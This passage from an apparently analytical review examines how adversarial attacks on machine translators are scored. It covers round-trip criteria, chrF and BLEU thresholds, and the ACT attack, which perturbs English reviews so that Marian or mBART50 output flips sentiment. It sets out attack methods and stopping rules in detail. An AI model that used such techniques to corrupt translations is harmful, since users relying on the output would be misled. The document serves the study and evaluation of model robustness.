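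A separate experiment, which does not depend on a source similarity score, supports the view that Unconstrained often changed what the correct translation would be. Michel and colleagues trained translation models on perturbed sentences but kept the original reference translations. For French, training only on Unconstrained sentences lowered the chrF score on ordinary text from 55.67 to 53.39, while training on CharSwap sentences left it nearly unchanged at 55.60. Czech and German showed the same pattern. Michel and colleagues think the scores fell probably because the original references were no longer acceptable translations of the Unconstrained sentences.

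The choice of chrF may still have helped CharSwap, since swapping two letters leaves most character sequences intact. When Michel and colleagues measured source similarity with METEOR instead, kNN scored higher than CharSwap in Czech and German, though not in French. The correlation between chrF and human judgments was also lowest for the CharSwap sentences, at 0.383 compared with about 0.60 for the other two attacks.

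### Where the sum gives the wrong answer

One of the paper's examples of an unsuccessful attack looks like a real translation failure. CharSwap changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the output went from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The new output drops the month, but the relative decrease is zero, presumably because the reference begins "This is", which the new output matches better. Source similarity is only 0.54, although a French reader would have little trouble with the typos.

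Negation can cause the opposite error. Suppose an attack changes "The hotel is close to the station" to "The hotel is not close to the station", and the translation correctly changes from "L'hôtel est proche de la gare" to "L'hôtel n'est pas proche de la gare". If the first French sentence is also the reference, chrF gives a source similarity of 0.87 and a relative decrease of 0.23. The sum is 1.10, so a correct translation counts as a successful attack.

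Adding "not" changes the score only slightly, although it reverses the meaning. The same reversal changes the score more in French, where it takes two words, than in English, where it takes one. The gap could be wider for a translator from Turkish, in which the negative may be just "ma" in the middle of a verb (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020, *It's not a Non-Issue*). The same paper found that automatic scores agreed less with human judges' rankings of translation systems when sentences contained negation. For Chinese to English, the rank correlation for a variant of chrF was 0.52 with negation and 0.73 without, although some language pairs did not follow the pattern.

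The two halves of the sum also have different starting scores. An unchanged source sentence scores 1, but the original translations in these experiments averaged only 0.46 to 0.60 against their references. Dividing by the starting score corrects for this at the top of the scale but not at the bottom, because even unrelated English sentences share some letters and so score above 0. The human study tested the similarity scores separately, not whether a sum above 1 matched people's judgement that the translator had failed. Translating the output back would allow both comparisons in one language, but the second translator could also make mistakes.

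The choice of score can decide whether an attack appears to work. Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, subtracted the similarity of the two translations from the similarity of the two source sentences. For simulated typing errors, the gap was 0.25 with chrF, meaning that the translation had changed more than the source, but −0.01 with BERTScore, which compares the vectors a language model gives to words in context.

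### Newer scores

In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, Michel (2021) still considered it unclear how to measure the similarity of two sentences efficiently. By then, translation researchers were increasingly using scores based on language models, such as BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET. The last two learn from human ratings of translations.

*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tested translation-quality scores on 31,000 examples, most of which pair a translation with a copy containing one deliberate error. A score passes if it is lower for the damaged copy. On critical errors, which include negations, antonyms and wrong numbers, BLEU passed 80% of the time, a version of chrF 91%, COMET 96% and a version of BLEURT 99%.

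A drop of any size counts as a pass, but the source-plus-target measure depends on how large the drop is. BERTScore reacted several times more strongly to a sentence in lower case than to a wrong number. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) report in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* that BLEURT gave 0.67 to a sentence that contradicted its reference. They trained a replacement, NegBLEURT, whose sensitivity to negation on the DEMETR examples was 0.93, compared with 0.15 for BLEURT. It was also more sensitive to misspellings (0.28 compared with 0.06), so it might underrate source similarity for attacks such as CharSwap. *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) tests another option, which is to combine overlap scores with learned ones.

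Learned scores can also exaggerate the damage. *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (Huang and Baldwin, 2023) includes a case where changing "a large pot" to "a large casserole" lowered COMET by 2.4 standard deviations but the human rating by less than one. BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET fell significantly more than human ratings in 25 of 36 combinations of score, test year and attack. Huang and Baldwin kept only changes that lowered the score by more than one standard deviation, which makes this result more likely, but an attack that searches for low scores selects its examples in much the same way. Searching for high scores can fail too. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) found that a translator trained to maximise BLEURT produced nearly the same high-scoring sentences whatever the source.

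Huang and Baldwin also explain that a low score is hard to interpret, because either the score is faulty or the check on meaning missed a real change. The usual check is another model of sentence similarity, so it may share the score's weaknesses. They therefore relied on human ratings instead.

### Later attacks and translators

Some later attack papers measure damage to the input and damage to the output separately. *TransFool* (2023) counts an attack as successful when the translation's BLEU score falls by more than half, and it also reports how similar the original and perturbed source sentences are. It describes the successes of two rival attacks as invalid because those attacks did not preserve the source meaning. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) reports that its attack halved BLEU on average while semantic similarity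 stayed above 0.85.

Those figures resemble the successful worked case, where the sum was 1.35. But a semantic similarity of 0.85 may be weaker evidence of similar meaning than it seems, because the sentence encoder that Chiang and Lee tested gave scores almost that high even after random word replacements.

The 2019 ranking of attacks may not hold for newer translators either. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) swapped neighbouring letters in a growing share of the words and estimated how many COMET points a translator would lose if every word were affected. In French-to-English translation, the estimated loss was 66 points for a conventional model trained only on that language pair and about 6 for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. The swaps were random, so a targeted search might do more damage. They gave COMET the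 clean source sentence and its reference, which assumes that the swaps didn't change the correct translation. That is reasonable for typos that readers can undo, but it would not be for word substitutions like those of the Unconstrained attack.

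## Round-trip translation: separating the target translator from the auxiliary one

An evaluator can avoid using the old reference translation by translating the target model's output back into the source language. If this reproduces the attacked sentence, the target model probably translated it well. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed this test in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* to replace the requirement that an attack preserve the source's meaning. The attack can change the meaning because the attacked sentence is compared only with its own reconstruction.

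In one of their examples, an attack changed a phrase in a Chinese sentence and the target translated the new phrase correctly, but BLEU against the original reference fell from 39.2 to 2.9. The old reference can also hide a failure. In October 2020, Google Translate gave the same Chinese translation for "John Biden just win the election" and "John Biden just lost the election". Both outputs therefore got the same score against the old reference, although the second translation was wrong. In the terms used earlier, s and t were both true.

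### Comparing a sentence with its reconstruction

Let f be the target translator and g an auxiliary model that translates in the opposite direction. The original sentence x comes back as x̂ = g(f(x)), and the perturbed sentence x′ comes back as x̂′ = g(f(x′)). Zhang and colleagues measure the attack's effect as

E = sim(x, x̂) − sim(x′, x̂′),

where sim is the BLEU score. The attack succeeds if E reaches a chosen threshold. The perturbation must also be small, and the target must have translated the original sentence well enough to begin with. To compare attacks, they also divide E by sim(x, x̂) and average the result, which gives the mean percentage decrease.

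BLEU can make this measure erratic on short sentences. Suppose the backward translator returns "John Biden just won the election" for both election sentences. If the original had read "won", its round trip would score 1. The attacked sentence would share five of its six words with its reconstruction but no four-word sequence, so standard BLEU would score it 0 and the measure would register a total loss. But the published original reads "win", so its round trip also scores 0, and the measure registers no loss for the same translation error. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) found that BLEU also penalises a reconstruction that merely paraphrases the source.

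Zhang and colleagues' attack replaces 20% of the words in a sentence and searches for the replacements that most increase E. On Chinese-to-English translation, it produced a mean percentage decrease of 94% for an older recurrent network and 96% for a Transformer. Replacing random words gave 43% and 49%. They used the same score to guide the search and to measure its success, so the search could exploit weaknesses in either translator.

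### When the backward translator is at fault

A poor reconstruction may come from errors in f, g or both. Cao, Li and colleagues (2020) had already met this problem in software testing. In *SemMT*, they used round trips to look for errors in Google Translate, and they note that an error found this way may come from either direction.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by using a very accurate backward translator, which they call an oracle. For Chinese, they fine-tuned it on the NIST test sets, from which they also took the sentences to attack. It scored 82.9 BLEU on those sets, compared with 36.7 and 41.6 for the two target models in the other direction. That score measures how well the oracle recovers sentences it was fine-tuned on, and it may recover altered versions of them much less well. If so, the original sentences get an unfairly high round-trip score, and any perturbation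 will appear to do damage.

Fine-tuning can also teach a backward translator to restore familiar wording. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, planted errors in translated manuals for farm machinery and had a small language model translate them back into English. Fine-tuning the model on similar manuals raised its chrF score on unaltered text from 50.9 to 70.7, but the share of planted errors still visible in the English fell from 87% to 67%. That share excludes errors that removed a condition, which the automatic check couldn't judge reliably. For instructions weakened from "must" to "should", the share fell from 94% to 30%, because the model often put "must" back. The weakening disappeared most often in text close to the training manuals.

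Oksanen's study is a proof of concept with no adversarial attacks. The backward translator's tendency to restore the usual wording hid errors in the manuals, but in an attack test it could create false ones. Suppose an attack changes "huge" to "light" and the target translates "light" correctly, but the backward translator restores "huge". The reconstruction then does not match the attacked sentence, and the test wrongly attributes the auxiliary model's change to the target.

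The choice of auxiliary model can affect scores even on ordinary round trips. *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation* (2024) compared several translators between Italian and Ladin, a minority language of northern Italy. Round-trip scores were lower when a different model did the reverse translation, but the test sentences came from the training data.

Using the same backward translator for every target also makes it harder to show that an attack transfers to other systems. Zhang and colleagues ran their attacked Chinese sentences through the online translators Baidu and Bing, then used the same oracle to translate the English back into Chinese. The round-trip BLEU score fell from 41.8 to about 18 for Baidu and from 38.2 to about 15 for Bing. However, a perturbation that exploits the oracle could lower the score for every target paired with it. Some of the failures were real, as when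 Baidu turned the chairperson of a convention into the president of the National People's Congress, but the fall in BLEU doesn't show how many were.

*Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the auxiliary model, the backward translator, is clearly at fault. An attack replaces the Chinese word for "huge" with one for "light". The target translates the new sentence well, but the backward translator translates that output poorly, so the single round trip counts this as a successful attack on the target.

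### Adding a trip from the target side

To remove such cases, Lai and colleagues add a round trip that starts and ends in the target language. Let r be the reference translation of the original sentence and y′ = f(x′) the target's translation of the perturbed one. The backward translator turns each into the source language, and the target model translates it again, giving r̂ = f(g(r)) and ŷ′ = f(g(y′)). Their criterion uses two relative losses:

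- **Source-side loss** = [sim(x, x̂) − sim(x′, x̂′)] / sim(x, x̂).
- **Target-side loss** = [sim(r, r̂) − sim(y′, ŷ′)] / sim(r, r̂).

An attack succeeds if the source-side loss is above a threshold β and the target-side loss is below a threshold γ. The idea is that if y′ changes little in its own round trip, the backward translator probably handled it well, so the loss on the first round trip must have come from the target translator. For English to German and English to French, both thresholds were 0.5. For Chinese to English, γ was also 0.5 but β was only 0.01, so almost any source-side loss met the first condition.

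Suppose the source-side score falls from 0.60 for the original sentence to 0.20 for the perturbed one. The loss is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5. If the target-side score falls from 0.58 to 0.52, the loss is 0.06 / 0.58 = 0.10 and the rule accepts the attack. If the target-side score instead falls to 0.15, the loss is 0.43 / 0.58 = 0.74 and the rule rejects the attack.

Lai and colleagues list three ways to get a large source-side loss. The table adds the result that the second trip should normally give.

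| Forward translation | Backward translation | Did the target fail? | Expected target-side loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Good | Yes | Small | Accept |
| Poor | Poor | Yes | Large | Reject |
| Good | Poor | No | Large | Reject |

The rule handles the first and third rows correctly, but in the second it discards a real failure because the auxiliary translator failed too. A success rate based on this rule could therefore be too low. If both translators tend to fail on hard sentences, the rule will discard more real failures on those sentences.

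In a fourth case, the target translator makes an error and the backward translator repairs it. The source-side loss is then small, so the case never reaches the second test. Oksanen recounts an early example in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" was translated back perfectly.

### What the second trip can get wrong

The second trip starts from y′, which the backward translator already turned into x̂′ on the first trip, so it adds only the target's translation of x̂′. Apart from the scores for the original sentence, the criterion therefore tests whether x′ and x̂′ differ while the target translates them in much the same way.

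That pattern fits the election example, where the target gave "lost" and "won" the same translation. It also fits a harmless paraphrase. If the backward translator returns a synonym for a word in x′, BLEU falls on the source side, but the target may translate both words identically. The rule then accepts the attack although neither translator made a mistake. This happens especially easily when β is 0.01.

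The target can also mask an error by the backward translator. Suppose the target correctly translates the Chinese word for "lightweight" as "light", and the backward translator translates that into the Chinese word for lamplight. The target may then translate this wrong word as "light" again. The source-side loss is large and the target-side loss is small, so the rule attributes the error to the target, even though its translation was correct.

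The rule can also make the opposite error and reject a real failure. This happens when the target translates x′ badly, the backward translator faithfully translates the result back, and the target then fails again on that reconstruction, making the target-side loss large. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that errors in this last step may remove "a small number" of authentic examples, but they don't report how many.

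Even the starting scores for the two trips differ in kind. On the target side, r is usually a human translation and y′ is a machine translation. Machine output may be easier for another translator to reconstruct, and then the target-side loss can be negative and the attack passes easily.

### Evidence from training

Lai and colleagues tested the criterion mainly by using the examples that met it as training data. An attack may change the meaning of the source, so each example needed a new reference translation. To make one, they used a masked language model, which fills gaps in a text, to change the matching phrase in the original reference. For example, when an attack replaced the Chinese word for "support" with the word for "oppose", the model made the same change in the English.

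The experiments used 1.25 million Chinese–English sentence pairs, 5.86 million English–German pairs and about 2 million English–French pairs. The attack replaced up to 20% of the phrases in each source sentence. The following numbers of examples passed each criterion:

| Translation | Original pairs | Passed single round trip | Passed both trips | Removed by second trip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
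| Chinese to English | 1,252,977 | 1,236,485 | 956,308 | 22.7% |
| English to German | 5,859,951 | 2,670,044 | 2,336,285 | 12.5% |
| English to French | 2,037,962 | 1,639,661 | 1,466,756 | 10.5% |

For Chinese, the first test excluded very little, since the number of examples that passed was 98.7% of the number of original pairs. The paper describes the 10% removed for French as "fake adversarial examples", but that figure is only the share the rule discarded. The rule may have discarded some examples where both translators failed and kept some that were false. The 10% therefore doesn't measure the rate of false successes or set a lower or upper limit on it.

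Training on the filtered examples improved the translators. The researchers tested them on sentences with deleted, swapped, repeated or replaced words. For every type of noise, the BLEU score averaged over three noise levels was higher than after training on single round-trip examples. Most gains were between 0.01 and 0.58 points. The largest were 1.1 points for deleted words in Chinese and about 1.5 points for swapped and repeated words in English-to-German translation.

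On English–French text with naturally occurring typos and grammar errors, the model trained on the filtered examples scored 36.36, compared with 35.73 for the one trained on single round-trip examples and 35.02 without adversarial training. Performance on clean text didn't suffer. The average for Chinese rose from 43.06 with single round-trip examples to 43.48 with the filtered ones.

These gains are only indirect evidence that the criterion identifies the translator at fault. The second trip may also remove sentences with strange wording or poorly rewritten references, which could improve training regardless of which translator had failed. Some of the noise tests also changed words in the source but still compared the translations with the original references. Lai and colleagues recognised this problem and added round-trip scores, for which they fine-tuned the backward translator on the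 test set, as in the 2021 study. The filtered examples did best on those scores too, but the scores can include the same errors by the auxiliary translator that the criterion was meant to remove.

Another experiment measured how well the original target model translated the selected examples. Its average BLEU score against the rewritten references was 11.2 when only the source-side test applied and 8.0 with the strictest setting of γ. Lai and colleagues took the lower score as a sign that a stricter γ selects more effective attacks.

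The strictest setting was γ = −10, which makes this result hard to interpret. For the target-side loss to fall below −10, the attacked translation must score more than 11 times as high on its round trip as the original reference. BLEU can't exceed 1, so the reference must score below about 0.09. The filter therefore selects sentences whose references scored very low on the round trip before any attack. These sentences may be difficult for the target to translate, and the references rewritten by the language model may be faulty as well.

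The paper reports no human check of how many single round-trip examples were false. Bilingual readers would need to judge the forward translations in samples of the accepted and rejected examples. The accepted sample would give the criterion's precision, and the rejected sample would show how many real failures it discarded.

### Round trips since 2022

The doubly round-trip criterion does not appear to have become a standard way to score attacks. The later attack TransFool, for example, reports source similarity and the fall in translation quality separately. *Lost In Translation* (Bhandari and Chen, 2023) cites the 2021 attack but uses round trips to test attacks on a text classifier, so it doesn't need to establish whether a translator made an error. It translates attacked reviews into another language and back to see whether the attack still works. On average, more than 66% of the examples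 from six attacks stopped working after a round trip through at least one of three languages. The paper then builds an attack that keeps only examples that survive translation.

Researchers are again using single round trips to compare language models. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, tested three models in two versions each. The models' round-trip scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with user ratings. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, applied the method to more than 50 models and 29 target languages. They used a panel of three language models to compare the original English with the reconstruction, and checked the panel's judgments against those of professional annotators.

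In M-GATE the tested model translates in both directions, so an error in either direction counts against the same model. Judging an attack on a one-way translator means judging only that translator's output for a single sentence. Oksanen cites earlier work in which round-trip scores based on meaning agreed well with human ratings of whole translation systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. Round-trip scores can therefore be useful for ranking translators but unreliable for deciding whether a particular attack succeeded.

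## Changing the sentiment of a translation with a guiding classifier

Some people who use a translation model care less about exact wording than about one fact, such as whether a reviewer liked a film. An attack can try to reverse just that fact. To search for a reversal automatically, the attack needs a guiding classifier to label the sentiment of each translation. If the classifier mislabels one, the search can end before the translation model has made a mistake.

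Sadrizadeh and colleagues designed their attack, ACT (short for "Altering Class of Translation"), with this problem in mind and published the final version in March 2024. The attack targets the translator. The attacker uses their own classifier only to determine the class of a translation. A valid attack keeps the sentiment of the English sentence and makes the translator produce French with the opposite sentiment, so t is true while s and f are false.

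### Two conditions for stopping the search

ACT adapts two word-replacement attacks on text classifiers, TextFooler and BAE. BAE works in a similar way but has BERT suggest the new words. Both normally stop when the attacked classifier changes its label. ACT instead sends each altered sentence through the translator, gives the translation to the classifier, and stops only if two conditions hold:

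- **The translation has changed.** The BLEU score between the new translation and the translation of the original sentence is below 0.4.
- **The classifier is confident.** A classifier calculates a raw score for each class, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The highest logit among the wrong classes must exceed the logit of the correct class by more than 2.

With two classes, a gap of 2 means the new class has a probability of about 88%, while changing the label requires only slightly more than 50%.

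ACT also changes the order in which the attack tries words. Where TextFooler ranks them only by their effect on the classifier's score, ACT uses a sum:

S = w + 3 × BLEU(old translation, new translation),

where w is the logit of the correct class. The importance of a word is the fall in S when ACT deletes it. Suppose that deleting one word lowers w by 0.5 and BLEU from 1 to 0.6. S then falls by 0.5 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.7. Deleting another word lowers w by 1.2 but BLEU only to 0.9, so S falls by 1.5. ACT tries the first word first, although the second has more effect on the classifier.

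All three changes are meant to prevent cases where only the classifier errs. The BLEU condition rejects a flip when the translation has hardly changed, the logit condition rejects a flip close to the classifier's decision boundary, and the word ranking steers the search towards words that affect the translation model's output.

None of them addresses s. BLEU falls both when the translator makes a mistake and when it correctly follows a change in the meaning of the English, so an evaluator can't tell from a low score which of the two happened.

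### Where the BLEU condition fails

The BLEU condition does not exclude every case in which only the classifier was fooled. In the film-review pair, the gloomy French translation that fooled the classifier has a BLEU score close to zero, so it meets this condition, and only the logit condition could have excluded it.

The condition can also reject real failures. Sadrizadeh and colleagues give the example of "a solidly entertaining little film", which Marian translated as "un petit film très divertissant". ACT replaced "entertaining" with "goofy", and the output became "un petit film complètement dégueulasse", which calls the film disgusting. The two translations differ by two words, and the BLEU score between them is about 0.3. If Marian had kept "très" and mistranslated only the adjective, the output would have been just as negative, but BLEU would have been 0.54 and the search would have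 continued.

In a longer sentence, one wrong word lowers BLEU even less. The attack must then alter more of the English to get BLEU below 0.4, so its meaning is more likely to change too.

### Results on three datasets

Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked Marian's separate French and German models and the French output of mBART50, a multilingual translator. They used two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and MR, and AG's News, whose items each belong to one of four topics. These datasets have class labels but no reference translations.

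For each translator, the researchers translated the training sentences and trained two classifiers on the results, a GPT-2 model to guide the search and a BERT model to score the finished attacks. For comparison, they ran three earlier attacks that try to damage a translation regardless of its class. Of these three, TransFool had the highest success rate in every test.

| Dataset | Translator | TransFool | ACT based on TextFooler | ACT based on BAE |
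|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | Marian, French | 10.21% | 40.23% | 38.08% |
| SST-2 | Marian, German | 12.35% | 40.84% | 31.61% |
| SST-2 | mBART50, French | 9.48% | 39.35% | 41.04% |
| MR | Marian, French | 10.56% | 36.37% | 31.64% |
| MR | Marian, German | 14.63% | 26.50% | 21.00% |
| MR | mBART50, French | 12.71% | 40.71% | 32.15% |
| AG's News | Marian, French | 3.30% | 22.84% | 7.58% |
| AG's News | Marian, German | 3.43% | 18.36% | 7.19% |
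| AG's News | mBART50, French | 5.34% | 27.85% | 9.07% |

TransFool was not designed to change the class, so its low success rates do not make it a poor attack. They suggest that a translation can lose much of its quality and still have the same sentiment. Some of its successes may also be classifier errors. The classifier that scored the Marian attacks in French misclassified about 9% of the unattacked SST-2 translations and 16% of those from MR, so such errors could account for a good part of a 10% success rate.

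The main result, 40.23%, may be slightly inflated because Sadrizadeh and colleagues chose the two thresholds and the weight of 3 from trial runs on the same translator and dataset. The successful attacks in that test changed 21% of the words on average, or three to four words in a typical 17-word review. The average similarity of the English sentences was 0.84, but this is weak evidence that their meaning was preserved, because Chiang and Lee's random replacements also scored high.

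### What counted as a success

Some of the published examples are clear translator errors. An attack on mBART50 changed only "thing" to "one" in the phrase "the funniest thing in the world" in a scathing review. The English still described the film as a "startlingly unfunny comedy", but the new French translation described it as surprisingly fun. An attack on the German version of Marian replaced "irritating" with "distasteful" in a complaint about a cartoon. Marian translated "distasteful" as "geschmackvollsten", or "most tasteful", turning the complaint into praise.

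Other examples are harder to classify. One review calls a film "so stale" that its liveliest scene uses clips from *Scarface*. After the attack changed "in fact" to "in circumstance" and "uses" to "used", Marian mistranslated the unchanged word "stale" as "stable". Sadrizadeh and colleagues count this as positive because "stable" is a positive adjective. A French reader might still take the sentence as criticism, since the liveliest scene relies on clips from another film.

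In another example, Marian mistranslated the review even before the attack. In the English review, the actor Robin Williams "absolutely nails" a character's infatuation. Marian translated "nails" as "clous", which means metal nails, and the classifier labeled the result positive. The attack replaced "absolutely" with "too", and the French became "trop clous", which the classifier labeled negative. Both translations are close to nonsense, so the change of label is little evidence of what the perturbation did to the translator.

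With news, it is even easier to mistake a translation error for a change of topic. An attack replaced "flights" with "boeing" in a story about cuts at Chicago's O'Hare airport. In Marian's translation, officials then planned to cut 37 "sangliers" (wild boars), and the label changed from business to world affairs. The mistranslation is real, but it doesn't make the story about world affairs. If readers would still file it under business, only f is true as far as the class is concerned.

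### Why stricter conditions raised the success rate

Sadrizadeh and colleagues also ran the TextFooler version of ACT against Marian with weaker stopping rules. BLEU is on a scale from 0 to 100 here, so the limit of 0.4 corresponds to 40. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, and the last column gives its relative increase from the original English to the attacked English.

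| Stopping rule | Success | BLEU between translations | Source similarity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Label changes | 28.12% | 58.16 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Logit gap above 2 | 37.70% | 52.19 | 0.87 | 1.26 |
| BLEU below 0.4 | 36.19% | 31.90 | 0.85 | 1.83 |
| Both conditions | 40.23% | 29.66 | 0.84 | 2.00 |

The attack succeeds more often when it has to satisfy more conditions because one classifier guides the search and another scores the result. If the search stops at the first change of label, it often stops at a sentence that only the guiding classifier misclassifies, so the attack fails when the scoring classifier judges it. Stricter conditions keep the search going until it finds a stronger example.

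Part of the rise from 28% to 40% therefore probably comes from fewer misreadings peculiar to the guiding classifier. But under the stricter search, the English sentences' similarity to the originals also fell from 0.89 to 0.84, and the rise in their perplexity more than doubled. If the search also changed the sentiment of more English sentences, any classifier would detect the new sentiment in a faithful translation, which would also raise the success rate. Sadrizadeh and colleagues did not report how often the sentiment class of the English sentences changed under each rule.

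Using BLEURT, a learned score, instead of BLEU to measure the change in the translation raised the success rate to 45.39%, but lowered source similarity to 0.82 and raised the time per sentence from 27 to 83 seconds. BLEURT is better than BLEU at recognising paraphrases, so it should be harder to satisfy the condition just by making the translator choose different words. But changing the source sentence also lowers the BLEURT score.

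### Attacks aimed at the classifier

Sadrizadeh and colleagues changed the goal of the attack in two further experiments. One targeted the translator and the classifier together, as a single system. Such a system is useful when someone has a classifier for one language but needs to classify text in another. Fooling the classifier then counts as a success, because the system outputs the wrong label.

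Sadrizadeh and colleagues report a much higher success rate for this attack than for ACT, with smaller changes to the translations. BLEU between the old and new translations was 59.08, compared with 29.66 for ACT. This is close to the 58.16 in the first row of the table above. The search there also stopped when the label changed, but success was only 28.12%. The two experiments may have used nearly the same search, with one scored by the classifier under attack and the other by the held-out classifier. If so, the difference between their success rates shows how often the label changed under the attacked classifier but not under the held-out one.

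The other experiment tried to fool only the classifier. It required the translation to stay similar, with BLEU above 0.8, and changed the weight of 3 in the word ranking to −7 so that the attack avoided words important to the translation. BLEU between the translations averaged 71.92. This confirms that an attack on the English input can change the classifier's output while leaving most of the translation unchanged.

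A low BLEU score does not show that the translator was at fault. An attack with a low score could have changed the meaning of the English or produced unusual wording that the classifier mislabeled. These experiments varied the attacker's goal, and nobody read the translations to see which component had erred.

Some BLEU averages also fall outside the thresholds. The average of 71.92 is below the required minimum of 80, and the BAE version's successful attacks against Marian on SST-2 average 45.72, above the maximum of 40. The search and the final evaluation may have calculated BLEU differently or over different sets of sentences, so the averages are more useful for comparing experiments than for confirming that individual attacks met their conditions.

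### How independent the second classifier was

Keeping the scoring classifier out of the search removes errors that only the guiding classifier makes, but not errors that both classifiers share. Sadrizadeh and colleagues trained both classifiers on the same examples, which were training reviews translated by the target translator.

Each French training review presumably kept the label of its English original, even if Marian had mistranslated the review. If Marian regularly turned one kind of complaint into praise, both classifiers would be trained on that French praise with a negative label and could learn to classify it as negative. Both would then miss an attack that caused the same mistake, and it would go uncounted. Shared training can also lead both classifiers to count an attack that didn't change the translation's sentiment, if both have learned to rely too heavily on the same word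 and the attack makes that word appear.

One experiment hints at how much the shared training mattered. Sadrizadeh and colleagues replaced the guiding classifier with a ready-made French sentiment classifier and kept the rest of the attack the same. The success rate fell from 40.23% to 31.78%, while BLEU between the translations hardly changed. They attribute the fall to the new classifier's lower accuracy (83.72%, compared with 88.88% for the original).

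The fall of more than eight points may also have come from a difference in training data. The ready-made classifier had not been trained on Marian's translations of these reviews, so it probably shared fewer errors with the scoring classifier, and an attack guided by it would find fewer sentences that both misclassify. The experiment changed the guiding classifier's accuracy and training data at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

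Using two guiding classifiers raised the success rate to 46.03%. Sadrizadeh and colleagues recommend such an ensemble as a more reliable way to identify a translation's class, and it should remove errors that only one of the two makes. They do not name the second classifier. If it also scored the attacks, the score was no longer an independent check.

### When the English sentence changed class

Sadrizadeh and colleagues checked whether the attacks preserved the sentiment of the source by giving the English sentences to another classifier, which was 92% accurate on unattacked reviews. In the main test on Marian and SST-2, it assigned 72% of the attacked sentences to the same class as the originals. The other 28% are candidates for s.

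The English classifier may have misclassified some of these sentences. The attack chose words for their effect on a French classifier, but a word that is misleading in French can also be misleading in English. The English classifier may also have missed some sentences whose sentiment had changed. Sadrizadeh and colleagues did not ask people to read the English versions, relying instead on the human evaluations in the original TextFooler and BAE papers. Those evaluations covered attacks that stopped as soon as a text classifier's label changed. ACT keeps searching until the translation has changed as well, so its sentences may be further from the originals.

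In an additional run, the attack could use a sentence only if the English classifier gave it the same class as the original, and the success rate fell from 40.23% to 33.92%. If the 28% applies to the counted successes, deleting those cases would have lowered the rate to about 29%, so the search evidently found acceptable replacements for some of them.

The lower figure is a better estimate of the translator's failures, but the check depends on the accuracy of the English classifier. The search now has to find a sentence that one classifier labels as unchanged in English and another labels as changed in French. A sentence whose sentiment really changed in both languages can still qualify if the English classifier fails to detect the change.

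Changes to the source sentence's sentiment also complicate the evidence on transfer. Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested sentences made to attack Marian's French model on mBART50 and on Marian's German model, and on SST-2 the attacks still succeeded 32% and 25% of the time, respectively. A separate classifier scored the German translations, so a peculiarity of the French classifier can't explain the German result. But if an attack has turned a negative English review into a positive one, every good translator will produce a positive translation. We would therefore expect transfer across translators and languages whether the attacks changed the source's sentiment or exploited a weakness that the translators share.

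### What the French readers confirmed

The most direct evidence comes from people who read the French translations. Sadrizadeh and colleagues randomly chose 80 successful attacks on Marian that used SST-2 sentences and divided them between two surveys. Three native or highly proficient French speakers answered each survey, labelling every translation positive or negative, and each translation received the majority label.

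The paper reports 71.3% agreement (57 out of 80) between the readers and the labels in the dataset, which are the labels of the original reviews. Taken literally, this means the readers put 57 of the 80 translations in the same class as the original review, and the classifier was wrong about most of the counted successes. Yet Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude that most of the translations have the sentiment the classifier predicted. That conclusion fits only if the 71.3% is agreement with the classifier's labels, so the paper's description is probably a slip.

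On this reading, the precision of the success count is 57 out of 80, or 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 80%. Multiplying the reported success rate of 40.23% by this precision gives a corrected rate of about 29%, with a range of 24% to 32%. On the literal reading, the precision would be 29% and the corrected rate about 12%.

The attack may not have caused all 23 disagreements. The scoring classifier misclassified about 9% of ordinary translations, and the survey included no unattacked translations for comparison. The readers also had to choose between positive and negative, even for a garbled translation such as "trop clous".

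Sadrizadeh and colleagues then compared the old and new translations in each group. The average chrF score between them was 49.46 where readers and classifier agreed, and 52.05 where they disagreed. They interpret the lower score in the first group as evidence that the attack had mostly affected the translator. But the difference is only 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, and they give no measure of its uncertainty. Translations that the classifier misclassified had changed almost as much as those it classified correctly. Among attacks that already meet the BLEU condition, similarity between translations seems to be of little use for telling whether an attack changed the translation's sentiment or only fooled the classifier.

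The readers saw only the French, so they would also have confirmed faithful translations of reviews whose English had changed sentiment.

The English classifier's results suggest how much this could matter. Suppose it was right about the 28% of sentences whose class had changed, the same share holds for the counted successes, and nearly all of those sentences were translated faithfully. They would then be among the 71% of successes that the readers confirmed, leaving only 43% as translator failures, or about 17% of all attacks. If the English classifier was wrong about every sentence whose class it said had changed, the estimate would remain at 29% of attacks.

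The run that kept the English class fixed had no human check. Multiplying its 33.92% by the same 71% would be a mistake, because removing the faithful translations also removes successes that French readers would confirm. Under the assumptions of the previous paragraph, 43 real failures would remain among every 72 successes, so precision would be 60% and the corrected rate about 20%.

Even the lowest estimate based on 71% is above TransFool's uncorrected 10.21%, so ACT probably still leads on this dataset. The size of its lead is unclear because nobody checked TransFool's successes.

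### A parallel attack on perceived sentiment

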